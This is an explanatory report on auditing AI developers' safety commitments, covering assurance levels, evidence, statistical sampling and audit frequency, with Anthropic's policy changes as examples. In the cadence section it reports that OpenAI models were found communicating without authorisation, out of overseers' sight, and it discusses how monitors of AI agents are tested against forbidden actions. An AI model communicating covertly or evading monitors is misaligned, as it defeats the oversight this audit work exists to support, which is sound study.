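| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks. Use of several versions of a model through an online interface, and selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
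| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some view of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, internal records and interviews across the company | Negligence; selective use of favourable test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
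| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | New methods of evasion; hardware that someone compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor in the example would read the register and the approvals and mostly accept that they were complete. At AAL-2, the auditor would interview engineers and compare the register with samples of the logs, and might well find the March 6 change. But a manager who deliberately kept a model off the register could probably still hide it. An AAL-3 auditor would see changes to permissions as they happened, and could use computing records to look for large models missing from the register. At AAL-4, the auditor would assume the company might forge the logs.

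Higher levels also allow stronger conclusions. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model, after repeating the company's own tests. An AAL-3 auditor could state that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. An AAL-4 auditor could say the same even if the company were trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this last standard from arms control and think it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

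The cost estimates are very rough, but they suggest that fees are not the main obstacle for large developers. A $600,000 audit would cost a company at the $500 million Illinois threshold 0.12% of its annual revenue, not counting the time its own staff spend on the audit. Qualified people and access to secrets are harder to get.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in shared methods and ways to protect secrets. METR's staff at Anthropic probably now have much of the access that AAL-2 requires. Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready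 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were unsure of both dates.

A single level for a whole audit could mislead readers, because an auditor might spend months on the company's approval records but only a week testing its models. Giving a level for each conclusion would be clearer.

### When the company writes its own standard

The main objection to auditing companies against their own frameworks is that a compliance auditor, even at AAL-3, can only establish whether a company kept its promises, however little those promises meant. For example, Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its hacking ability. An auditor using the final version would have had no such threshold to check Grok 4 against.

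A better-documented change is Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it didn't. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version drops that language. It also moves a demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

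If Anthropic later released a model without this security, and the old policy would have required it, an auditor using that policy would probably have recorded a serious breach. An auditor using the new policy might have nothing to record, although the risk to the public would be the same. But the old policy was weaker than many readers thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic also kept the protections it already had.

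Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite:

- It had found the capability thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had become more interested in competitiveness.
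- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

Anthropic wrote in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said that it could have defined its future safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more open in return. By July, the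 Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

The new policy contains many procedures that an auditor can check. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are risky anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to govern the company, must approve it too. Anthropic still promises a roughly annual outside review of its main procedures, but limits this to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could pass the review in a year when its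 own report described the risk as high.

Smaller changes to a policy can also turn a failure into a pass. Anthropic (2026) includes on its page of policy updates a 2024 self-review in which it admitted finishing a round of model tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, giving the plausible reason that rushing makes tests worse. But an auditor who saw only the new policy would not know that the company had missed the old deadline.

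### Adequacy reviews and outside standards

Auditors should arguably judge the framework as well as compliance with it, and Anthropic has made some provision for this. Its policy allows for outside experts to review its risk reports, say whether the reasoning is sound, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. But the policy requires such a review only when a report both covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and is redacted so heavily that outside researchers couldn't judge its conclusions for themselves. Anthropic decides whether the model meets the first condition, and its leaders or the trust decide whether the redactions meet the second. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review at other times. METR's reviews show that Anthropic sometimes goes further than its policy requires.

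Auditors can also use standards from outside the company, such as its competitors' best practice. Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that this would work better for some subjects than others. On governance, a company that copied the best existing commitment on every point would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. An auditor could reasonably ask why a company has no senior executive responsible for risk when a competitor does. On analysing risk and deciding how much of it to accept, a company that copied the best of every framework would score only 39%, so competitors' practice would be much less useful as a standard.

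Best practice among competitors can also get worse. If the leading companies all drop their promises to pause, an auditor can't cite any of them as the standard. Aviation and nuclear power offer more stable standards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in such industries. But an auditor can't apply a numerical limit without a credible way to estimate the risk. Anthropic's inconclusive biology trial shows how hard that can be, even for a company with full access to its own models.

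An outside standard can become a box-ticking exercise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria measure whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is adequate. A company could score well for setting a clear threshold even if the threshold was far too high.

Competent auditors will therefore sometimes disagree about adequacy. They can report on compliance and adequacy separately, so that a dispute about how much risk is acceptable doesn't cast doubt on whether a reviewer signed a form.

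A compliance auditor can also make it harder for a company to benefit from a weak framework by testing each decision against the version in force at the time and listing every commitment the company weakened during the year, with its reasons. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers point out commitments that are too vague to check, and that companies replace optional wording with definite conditions. Under its 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic "may" ask outside experts for advice before final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. If the policy had specified when Anthropic must ask, an auditor could have checked whether it did.

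## Gathering evidence and choosing a sample

Once the auditor and the company have agreed what counts as a failure, the auditor must decide which kinds of evidence to ask for and how many records to open. The auditor has to sample because a large developer produces far more records than anyone could read.

### Four tiers of evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What an auditor can learn | Confidentiality |
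|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, interviews with executives, signed statements by managers | Who is supposed to be responsible for what | Public to medium |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails, interviews with the people who run a process | Whether a procedure exists and has left a trail | Low to medium |
| Operational | Interviews with other staff, meetings, message threads | How people really do the work, including habits nobody wrote down | Low to high |
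| Technical | System logs, monitoring dashboards, safety test results, the model itself | What the systems did | Mostly high |

The minimal review uses only structural evidence, the more ambitious one adds procedural evidence and staff interviews, and the comprehensive one uses all four tiers. Structural evidence is easy to gather because a few senior people can supply it and the auditor doesn't have to examine a working system. But an auditor who relied on it alone would be unlikely to notice that staff had stopped following the rules.

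A policy document can't show operating effectiveness, because it reads the same whether or not anyone follows it. Suppose a company adopts a policy in January that a reviewer from outside the project must approve each model before wide internal use. If engineers skip the review in June, the policy and the board minutes adopting it stay the same. To check whether the June review took place, the auditor needs evidence that would be different if it hadn't, such as a dated approval, an access log or the recollection of an engineer who was there.

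Operational evidence has weaknesses too. Staff who know an auditor will read their messages may have awkward conversations by phone instead. In interviews, they may fear retaliation or believe a confidentiality agreement forbids them to speak. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, which could matter at a company whose employees all gain from a successful release. Private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear statement from managers about what staff may tell the auditor all help.

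The auditor can learn most by comparing the tiers of evidence. For example, the organisation chart might name one reviewer while the approval emails come from her deputy. An engineer might mention that the deputy approves anything that arrives on a Friday, and the logs might show that he typically has the assessment open for 40 seconds.

### How auditors test a control

Besides inspecting auditors, the PCAOB writes the standards they follow. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, on auditing financial controls, ranks four tests from the least convincing to the most:

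- **Inquiry** means asking people. The auditor asks the reviewer how she decides whether to approve a model. Under the standard, inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works.
- **Observation** means watching people do the work. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, warns that this covers only the moment of the visit and that people may act differently while someone watches.
- **Inspection** means examining records, such as the approval and the access log.
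- **Re-performance** means carrying out the control again independently. The auditor could apply the company's criteria to the same assessment and see whether they lead to the same decision.

A walkthrough combines these tests on a single case. The auditor might follow one model from its entry in the company's register, through assessment and approval, until the access system lets staff use it. At each step, the auditor looks at the same screens as the staff and asks what they would do if something went wrong. In the earlier example, where 80 employees used a model before its approval, asking "Who else can lift this block?" would probably have revealed that any engineer could, before the auditor opened the logs.

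A walkthrough is usually enough to judge a control's design. But the auditor has seen only one case, and staff may have handled the others differently.

Inspection can also be too shallow. The Center for Audit Quality (2019) advises that confirming a reviewer's sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that the control was effective. The auditor should look at what the reviewer did, such as which results she questioned and whether the answers satisfied her. If she approved 12 models without comment, the auditor could re-perform a few of the reviews to see whether she should have rejected any of the models.

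Re-performance takes the most time, and it's harder with AI because a model can answer the same question differently on each run. If a model completed 31% of dangerous tasks in the company's test and 34% in the auditor's rerun, the company may have done nothing wrong. The company and the auditor should agree in advance how large a gap needs an explanation.

According to the PCAOB, auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does. For example, one log entry can prove that an engineer bypassed the block, but an auditor who finds no bypass in a hundred entries still can't be sure about the entries they didn't read.

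### Giving auditors access without causing a leak

The most informative evidence is often the most dangerous to share, and auditors are a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study of 247 third-party security incidents, about a dozen a year. The count isn't limited to auditors, and calculating a risk per audit would require knowing how many outsiders had access. But an auditor's notes would be especially useful to a thief, because they list the controls that don't work.

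Companies can keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room on their own premises, escort visitors, and check devices in and out. They can also give auditors monitored laptops. For some material, Brundage and colleagues suggest "clean teams", a practice from company mergers. Members of a clean team see confidential information but stay out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest.

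The audit firm can also assign one person to examine the security of the weights and another to examine release approvals, so that a thief who steals one auditor's files gets only some of the information. The lead auditor still has to combine the findings, since two weaknesses that look minor separately may be serious together. For example, a gap in monitoring matters much more if the unmonitored staff can also copy the weights.

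The auditor also has to keep its test questions secret, because a company that saw them could train its next model to pass the tests. In a secure testing environment, the auditor can run tests that the company can't see on a model that the auditor can't copy. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in production.

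Export controls may prevent auditors who are foreign nationals from seeing certain information, and privacy law limits access to some data. An auditor who works for several developers might carry one company's secrets to another, which is a concern because so few auditors are qualified.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion. Under US rules, if a company restricts an audit of its financial controls, the auditor must either decline to give an opinion or resign.

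### Start with a complete list

Before choosing a sample, the auditor has to establish that the list of records is complete. Suppose a company made 40 release decisions last year and four were defective. If it gives the auditor a list of the other 36, the auditor could check every one and find nothing wrong.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, says that an auditor who suspects a company has left sales out of its accounts should sample the shipping documents, because the missing sales will not be in the accounts. An auditor of AI governance can likewise start from records that staff keep for other reasons, such as access logs, computing bills or the settings of the public service, and look for the matching approvals. If a model appears in these records but not on the list of approvals, either the list is incomplete or nobody approved the model.

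The logs may have gaps too, so the auditor should compare several sources, preferably ones that different teams maintain. A manager who wants to hide a model would then have to falsify every source. The PCAOB requires financial auditors to test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to ensure that it is.

The auditor must also choose the sample. A manager who picks 59 files will probably choose the tidiest, and even an honest manager may avoid a project that people remember going badly. The auditor should finalize the list of files, number the entries and use a random number generator to select from them. Asking for the files at short notice also helps, because staff have less time to fill in missing forms.

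Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, every item should have a chance of selection, and the sample should ideally draw on the whole audit period. An auditor who checked only quiet months could miss what happened in the rush before a launch. If the company can't produce a selected record and the auditor can't check the case another way, the case ordinarily counts as a failure, since a company could otherwise improve its results by losing unfavorable records.

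### How many records to check

The deviation rate is the share of cases in which staff did not carry out a control as required. An auditor who finds no deviations in a sample can calculate how high the rate might still be among all the records.

If the true deviation rate is p, a randomly chosen record has a 1 − p chance of being clean. The chance that n records are all clean is therefore (1 − p)^n, as long as the sample is a small part of a large population. The auditor wants this chance to be small, so that a company with a deviation rate of p would be unlikely to produce a clean sample by luck. If C is the confidence the auditor wants, such as 95%, the sample must be large enough that:

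(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest sample that will do:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence that the deviation rate is below 5%, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), or 58.4. The auditor rounds up and needs 59 clean records. The same formula gives these sample sizes for other cases:

| Deviation rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
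|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When a population is large, its size has almost no effect on how many records an auditor needs to sample. An auditor needs about 59 clean records whether the company has 5,000 approvals or 5 million.

The 95% means that if the deviation rate were 5% or higher, the auditor would have found one or more deviations at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the company has a 95% chance of being compliant.

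With one failure among the 59, the auditor's best estimate of the deviation rate is 1 in 59, or 1.7%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence rises from just under 5% to about 8%. With two failures, the bound rises to just over 10%. In a similar example from the PCAOB, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low if an auditor finds no deviations in 60 items, but unacceptably high if the auditor finds two or more. The PCAOB leaves the case of one deviation to the auditor's judgment.

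A fairly careful company can easily fail a test that allows no deviations. If its true deviation rate is 1%, a sample of 59 records has about a 45% chance of including at least one deviation. An auditor who expects an occasional deviation can instead check 93 records and allow one, which gives the same 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. But the auditor has to choose this plan before looking at the records. An auditor who starts with 59, finds a deviation and keeps adding records until the results look better can't claim 95% confidence.

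A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. In the earlier SOC 2 example, three of 25 sampled former employees (12%) could still log in a week after leaving. If the 25 came from a large number of leavers, the true rate could be as high as 28%. Even if all 25 accounts had been closed on time, the true rate could still have been as high as about 11%.

### When there are only 40 decisions

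The formula doesn't work for small populations. A company that makes 40 release decisions a year can't supply a sample of 59. With so few records, each one the auditor checks also noticeably changes the makeup of the rest, so the auditor has to count the possible samples instead of using the formula.

Suppose again that four of the 40 decisions were defective, and that this time all 40 are on the list. The auditor picks 10 at random. The chance that all 10 come from the 36 sound decisions is:

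(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.30

Suppose a company made 40 decisions in a year and 4 of them were defective. An auditor who checks 10 at random, a quarter of the total, still has a 30% chance of missing all 4. Checking 20 gives a 94.7% chance of finding at least one, and checking 21 raises that chance above 95%.

If only one of the 40 releases was defective, the auditor would need to check 38 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Since a single untested release could cause serious harm, the auditor may as well check all 40.

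An auditor who checks all 40 release decisions and finds them sound can report that no release broke the rules last year, provided the auditor can recognise a defective decision. This is weaker evidence that the process is reliable, so the auditor should be more cautious about predicting next year. If each decision had an independent 7% chance of going wrong, the company would still make all 40 without a failure about one year in 18.

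### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar problem, with more at stake, when it checks that countries have not secretly taken nuclear material from civilian sites to make weapons. Its inspectors can't measure every item precisely. An accountant usually asks how common failures are, but IAEA inspectors start from the smallest loss that would matter. They call this a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive.

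*IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies. Each contains 5.2 kg of uranium-235, and a significant quantity in this type of fuel is 75 kg. To take that much, someone would have to replace at least 15 assemblies with dummies. Inspectors need to check five assemblies at random for a 50% chance of selecting at least one dummy. They also count all 100, because checking a sample wouldn't show whether an assembly is missing.

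To calculate the sample, inspectors use an approximation:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number of defective ones and β is the highest chance of missing all the defective items that the inspectors will accept. For the four bad release decisions among 40, with a 5% chance of missing all of them, the formula gives a sample of 22, one more than the exact answer. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the IAEA's formula never overstates the sample by more than three items in cases that matter for safeguards.

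The inspectors aim for a 90% chance of detection with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and 50% with material that would need further processing before anyone could use it in a weapon. They accept 20% for checks of the seals on this second kind of material. An AI auditor could also vary its effort, for example by demanding a higher chance of detection for decisions about dangerous models than for routine paperwork. A 50% chance of getting caught may be enough to deter a government that would face severe consequences, but it would do less to deter an AI company that expected only mild criticism in an audit report.

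Inspectors also allow for the chance that they will select a defective item and fail to recognise it. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains that somebody could empty a few containers completely or take a little from each of many. Taking a little from many makes it more likely that the sample will include an affected container, but only a precise measurement would reveal the loss, whereas an empty container is easy to recognise. The inspectors assume that their opponent will choose whichever mix of the two is hardest to detect.

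This matters for AI audits because a bad approval can look much like a good one. An auditor who checks 21 of the 40 release decisions has a 96% chance of selecting at least one of the four defective ones. If the auditor recognises a defective decision only half the time, the chance of detecting a problem falls to 71%. Checking all 40 would raise it only to 94%. The auditor might therefore do better to bring in a specialist who can recognise a bad safety test than to read more files.

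A thief can also spread the theft across different kinds of nuclear material. Bevill and colleagues studied an invented but realistic uranium enrichment plant, where inspectors sampled three kinds of container separately. By taking about a fifth of a significant quantity from one kind and the rest from another, a thief could keep the overall chance of detection down to 11.2%. An AI company could similarly skip a little required work in each of testing, approvals and monitoring, so that no single sample was likely to contain a failure. The auditor should therefore calculate the chance of finding no failures across all the controls, as well as the chance for each control separately.

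Most failures at AI companies probably come from carelessness, so planning every audit to catch clever deception would waste effort. That kind of planning makes more sense for the few controls that a company would have a strong reason to evade, such as those that can delay a major release.

### Rare failures and clustered records

Sampling is a poor way to show that a failure is extremely rare. To be 95% confident that a control fails less than once in 10,000 cases, an auditor needs to check about 30,000 cases and find no failures. At ten minutes per case, the review would take one person 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work. A company that makes 40 release decisions a year would take 750 years to make that many.

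Yet some controls have to be that reliable. Suppose a company's AI agents take 10 million actions a year and a monitor must check each one. If the monitor skips one action in 10,000, it will miss 1,000 a year. An auditor can test this kind of control more directly by creating difficult cases, such as having a test agent attempt 300 forbidden actions and counting how many the monitor catches. If it catches all 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of attempts like these. The result doesn't cover kinds of attempts that were left out of the test.

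The sample sizes above are also valid only if each record is independent evidence. Records from the same team often aren't, because the team shares a manager, habits and perhaps a misunderstanding of the rules. If one approval from a team is sound, the next one probably is too, so the auditor learns less from it.

Statisticians adjust for this by estimating how many independent records a clustered sample is worth:

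effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In this formula, m is the number of records from each team, and ρ is the correlation between records from the same team. A correlation of 0 means records from the same team are no more alike than records from different teams, and 1 means they are all the same. If an auditor takes 10 records from each of six teams and the correlation is 0.2, the 60 records provide as much information as about 21 independent records (60 / 2.8). If all 60 are clean, the auditor can rule out a deviation rate above roughly 13%, compared with 5% if the 60 records were independent.

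Taking fewer records from each team and covering more teams helps. With the same correlation, three records from each of 20 teams provide about as much information as 43 independent records. The auditor will rarely know the correlation in advance, but can estimate it from earlier audits or try several plausible values. Inspectors of plants and fruit have the same difficulty when pests gather in one part of a shipment, and *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual from the North American Plant Protection Organization, has a separate method for such cases.

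### Random, targeted or every record

A simple random sample lets the auditor make a claim about all the records, but it may leave out the few that matter most. Suppose a company has 1,000 routine approvals and 20 emergency ones, in which an executive let staff skip the usual wait. A random sample of 59 has about a 30% chance of including no emergency approvals.

In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the records into groups and samples each one separately. Here, the auditor could check all 20 emergency approvals and 59 randomly chosen routine ones. If two emergency approvals break the rules and all 59 routine ones are clean, the auditor can report a failure rate of 10% for emergencies and, with 95% confidence, less than 5% for routine cases. The best estimate for all 1,020 approvals is two failures, or about 0.2%. Adding the samples together and reporting two failures in 79, or 2.5%,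 would be wrong because the auditor checked a much larger share of the emergencies. The auditor should report the groups separately, because the 0.2% figure could distract readers from the problem with emergencies.

A risk-targeted sample consists of the records that look most likely to contain a problem, such as approvals granted at midnight or just before a launch. Testing these records is the quickest way to find failures, but under the PCAOB's evidence standard, auditors can't project the results to the remaining records. If four of the ten most suspicious approvals are defective, the auditor can report those four but can't claim that 40% of all approvals are defective.

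In the PCAOB's inspection of KPMG, all the serious deficiencies were in audits that inspectors had targeted. The 12 audits picked at random had none, but a sample that small can rule out only a deficiency rate above about 22%, so it doesn't show that KPMG's other audits were good.

Software can sometimes check every record, which removes sampling uncertainty. A short program could compare 10,000 approvals with the access logs and list every case where staff used a model before its approval. The PCAOB allows auditors to examine a whole population this way when they can automate the test effectively. Its newer rules, published in the Federal Register (2024), cover how auditors should investigate the items they identify and check that electronic information is reliable.

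False alarms can take up much of the time that software saves. If the program wrongly flags 1% of the 10,000 approvals, somebody has to look into 100 cases where nothing went wrong. A simple program can also check only facts in the records, such as dates and names. It can confirm that the reviewer approved a model on March 10, but not that she understood the assessment.

| Selection | What the auditor could claim | Main weakness |
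|---|---|---|
| Random | With 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of approvals broke the rules | May miss a small but important group |
| Stratified | The same kind of claim for each group | Needs enough records from every group |
| Risk-targeted | Four of the ten most suspicious approvals broke the rules | Gives no failure rate for the other approvals |
| Every record, by software | In all recorded cases, approval came before use | Misses failures that leave no trace in the data |

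An auditor can use several of these methods in one audit. Software could check the dates of all 10,000 approvals, while a person reads every emergency approval and a random 59 of the rest to judge the quality of the reviews.

An auditor could also have an AI model assess the quality of all 10,000 reviews. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to analyse material that is too sensitive for the auditor to see directly. But the auditor would need to know how often the model mistakes a bad review for a good one, which requires another sample. If people reread a random 59 of the reviews that the model passed and agree with it every time, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the passed reviews are bad, which could still be several hundred out of nearly 10,000.

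## Deciding how often to audit

Even a careful sample of a company's records describes only the past. A company that passes an audit in March can loosen a filter in April, and readers of the report may not find out until the next audit. How long they wait depends largely on how often audits take place and which events bring one forward.

### Four kinds of cadence

An ad hoc audit happens whenever the company decides to have one. Homewood and colleagues think this may suit a company that is new to such reviews, because it can choose a time when staff are free. But it can also choose a time when it expects to do well, and it may never commission a second audit. Ad hoc reviews are more useful in an emergency. Gomez and colleagues say that internal auditors can finish a narrow review of an urgent problem in six to eight weeks, though it gives only limited assurance.

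With audits at fixed intervals, readers know when to expect a report and will notice if it doesn't appear. The usual interval for high-risk subjects is a year. But the findings can go out of date long before the next audit, and staff who know when the auditors are coming might catch up on missing sign-offs in the month before and start skipping them again afterwards. Homewood and colleagues call this "review-time behavior".

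An event-triggered audit is prompted by an event specified in advance, such as a planned release or a serious incident. Staff still behave better when an audit is due, but before a release, that is when they most need to be careful. However, companies will resist an audit that could delay a launch, and a lapse can go on for a long time if no event draws attention to it.

In continuous monitoring, software checks a control continually, for example by comparing the models in use with the list of approvals every night. Once running, it takes little staff time. It typically fails by missing whatever nobody has connected to it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that document by the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all staff and all uses. Somebody also has to act on the alarms. According to a letter to Anthropic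 from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, an OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 that models were communicating without authorisation, but nobody escalated it as a serious problem.

### Matching frequency to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues would combine three of these methods, checking each part of a company about as often as that part changes. Governance, safety culture and security arrangements change slowly, so they suggest a deep review of these every six to twelve months. Training runs, releases and incidents would trigger their own reviews. Software would check whatever can change daily, such as the settings of the public service.

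Auditing one release procedure can require three kinds of review. An annual review could establish who has the authority to approve a model. A triggered review could examine whether those people had good evidence when they approved a particular model. A daily check could confirm that the public service still runs the approved version. The lead auditor then has to combine the results, because a sound approval doesn't cover a different version that the company switched to later.

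Brundage and colleagues would base the frequency of audits on how much damage a failure could do, as well as how quickly the subject changes, so the protection of model weights might deserve frequent checks even if it rarely changes. Governance at AI companies can also change quickly. Anthropic issued five new versions of its safety framework between February and July 2026, so an auditor reviewing that year would need to apply at least six versions, counting the one in force in January. A major rewrite should probably trigger a review too.

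### Conclusions that expire

An audit's conclusions can stop being true when the system changes, but readers tend to assume that the latest report still holds. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the assumptions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the ways users can reach the model. When one of these changes materially, the auditor would flag or downgrade the conclusion until somebody has reviewed it. They call this "live certification". Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply to amend its certificate.

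Suppose an auditor concludes on June 1 that a company's filters screen every exchange with its model for help with biological weapons. That conclusion depends on the website and the developer interface being the only ways to reach the model. On July 10 the company gives contractors a third way to reach it. The filters may work there too, but nobody has checked, so the auditor should flag the conclusion in July instead of waiting for the next annual report.

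Nobody has settled which changes should invalidate an audit's conclusions. If every software update did, few conclusions would last a week, but if only a new model did, a company could give an existing model much broader permissions without triggering a review. Brundage and colleagues say there is no agreement even on how large a gain in capability should require a new audit.

Different measures of capability can also disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, compares two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month's progress. But on a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%. A trigger based on the index might miss Model 2, while one based on the research test would probably require a review.

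The auditor should compare each new version with the last one audited, because small changes can add up. Suppose a gain of five points triggers a review and each update adds one point. The fifth update would then trigger a review, whereas comparing each version only with the one before would never trigger one, even after ten updates.

For now, the auditor and the company can agree in the contract on a list of events that trigger an audit. Factual triggers, such as staff turning off a filter, work better than ones that depend on judgment, because the company has less room to argue. An example of a trigger that depends on judgment is Anthropic's practice of publishing an extra risk analysis when it releases a model that it itself judges to be "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

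### How long a lapse goes unnoticed

The expected delay in finding a lapse depends on how often audits take place and how good they are. Suppose a lapse starts at a random time and continues until an audit finds it. If audits come every T months, the next one is T/2 months away on average. If each audit independently has a probability q of finding the lapse, it will take 1/q audits on average. The first comes after T/2 months and each of the others takes another T months, so the expected delay is:

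T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

| Months between audits | Chance that each audit finds the lapse | Expected delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 12 | 70% | 11.1 |
| 6 | 60% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 20% | 13.5 |

Quarterly audits can be much less thorough than annual ones and still find problems sooner. If an annual audit has a 70% chance of finding a given problem, quarterly audits will find it sooner on average as long as each has more than about a 24% chance. But rushed work can be worse, which is why Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six.

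These delays are long compared with the time between new models. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 in June, and released Opus 5 after the middle of July. That is a major model about every two months. Gomez and colleagues cited an industry figure of 110 days, based on older data. At Anthropic's pace, an 11-month lapse would span five or six releases, and a 4.5-month lapse about two.

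Companies publish their own risk reports less often than they release models. Anthropic published its first in February and its second on August 14, near the slow end of its three-to-six-month schedule. The second covered the models in use on July 15. Outside reviews add further delay. On March 12, METR published its review of Anthropic's February 11 report on sabotage risk, but its review of part of the February risk report did not appear until May 8.

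The formula's weakest assumption is that audits are independent of one another. A 70% chance of detection might mean that each audit has a 70% chance of catching any given lapse, or that auditors always catch seven out of ten kinds of lapse and never catch the other three, however often they audit.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a lapse that may have been of the second sort. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic's February risk report, published during the lapse, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. An auditor working from the same list of risks could have missed the lapse even with quarterly visits, so its length of 11 months may only coincidentally match the expected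 delay for a yearly audit with a 70% chance of success.

Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" and said other such gaps were now more likely to exist.

The formula also assumes that a lapse persists. A two-week lapse has only about a 4% chance of being under way when a yearly audit begins, so the auditor would normally have to find it in old logs. In the contractor case, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging.

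### Unannounced audits

Lapses may not start at random times either, because people relax after an inspection. US nursing homes get unannounced inspections about once a year, but 74% of these come between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one, so managers can roughly guess the date. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) used daily staffing records and patient assessments to measure the homes' effort, and found that it was low after an inspection and rose as the next one approached. Patients were more likely to die when effort was low, and the paper found no sign that this was because the homes had sicker patients then.

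If staff at an AI company relaxed in the same way and every lapse began just after an audit, the expected delay would be T/q. For the yearly audit with a 70% chance of success, the delay would rise from 11 months to 17.

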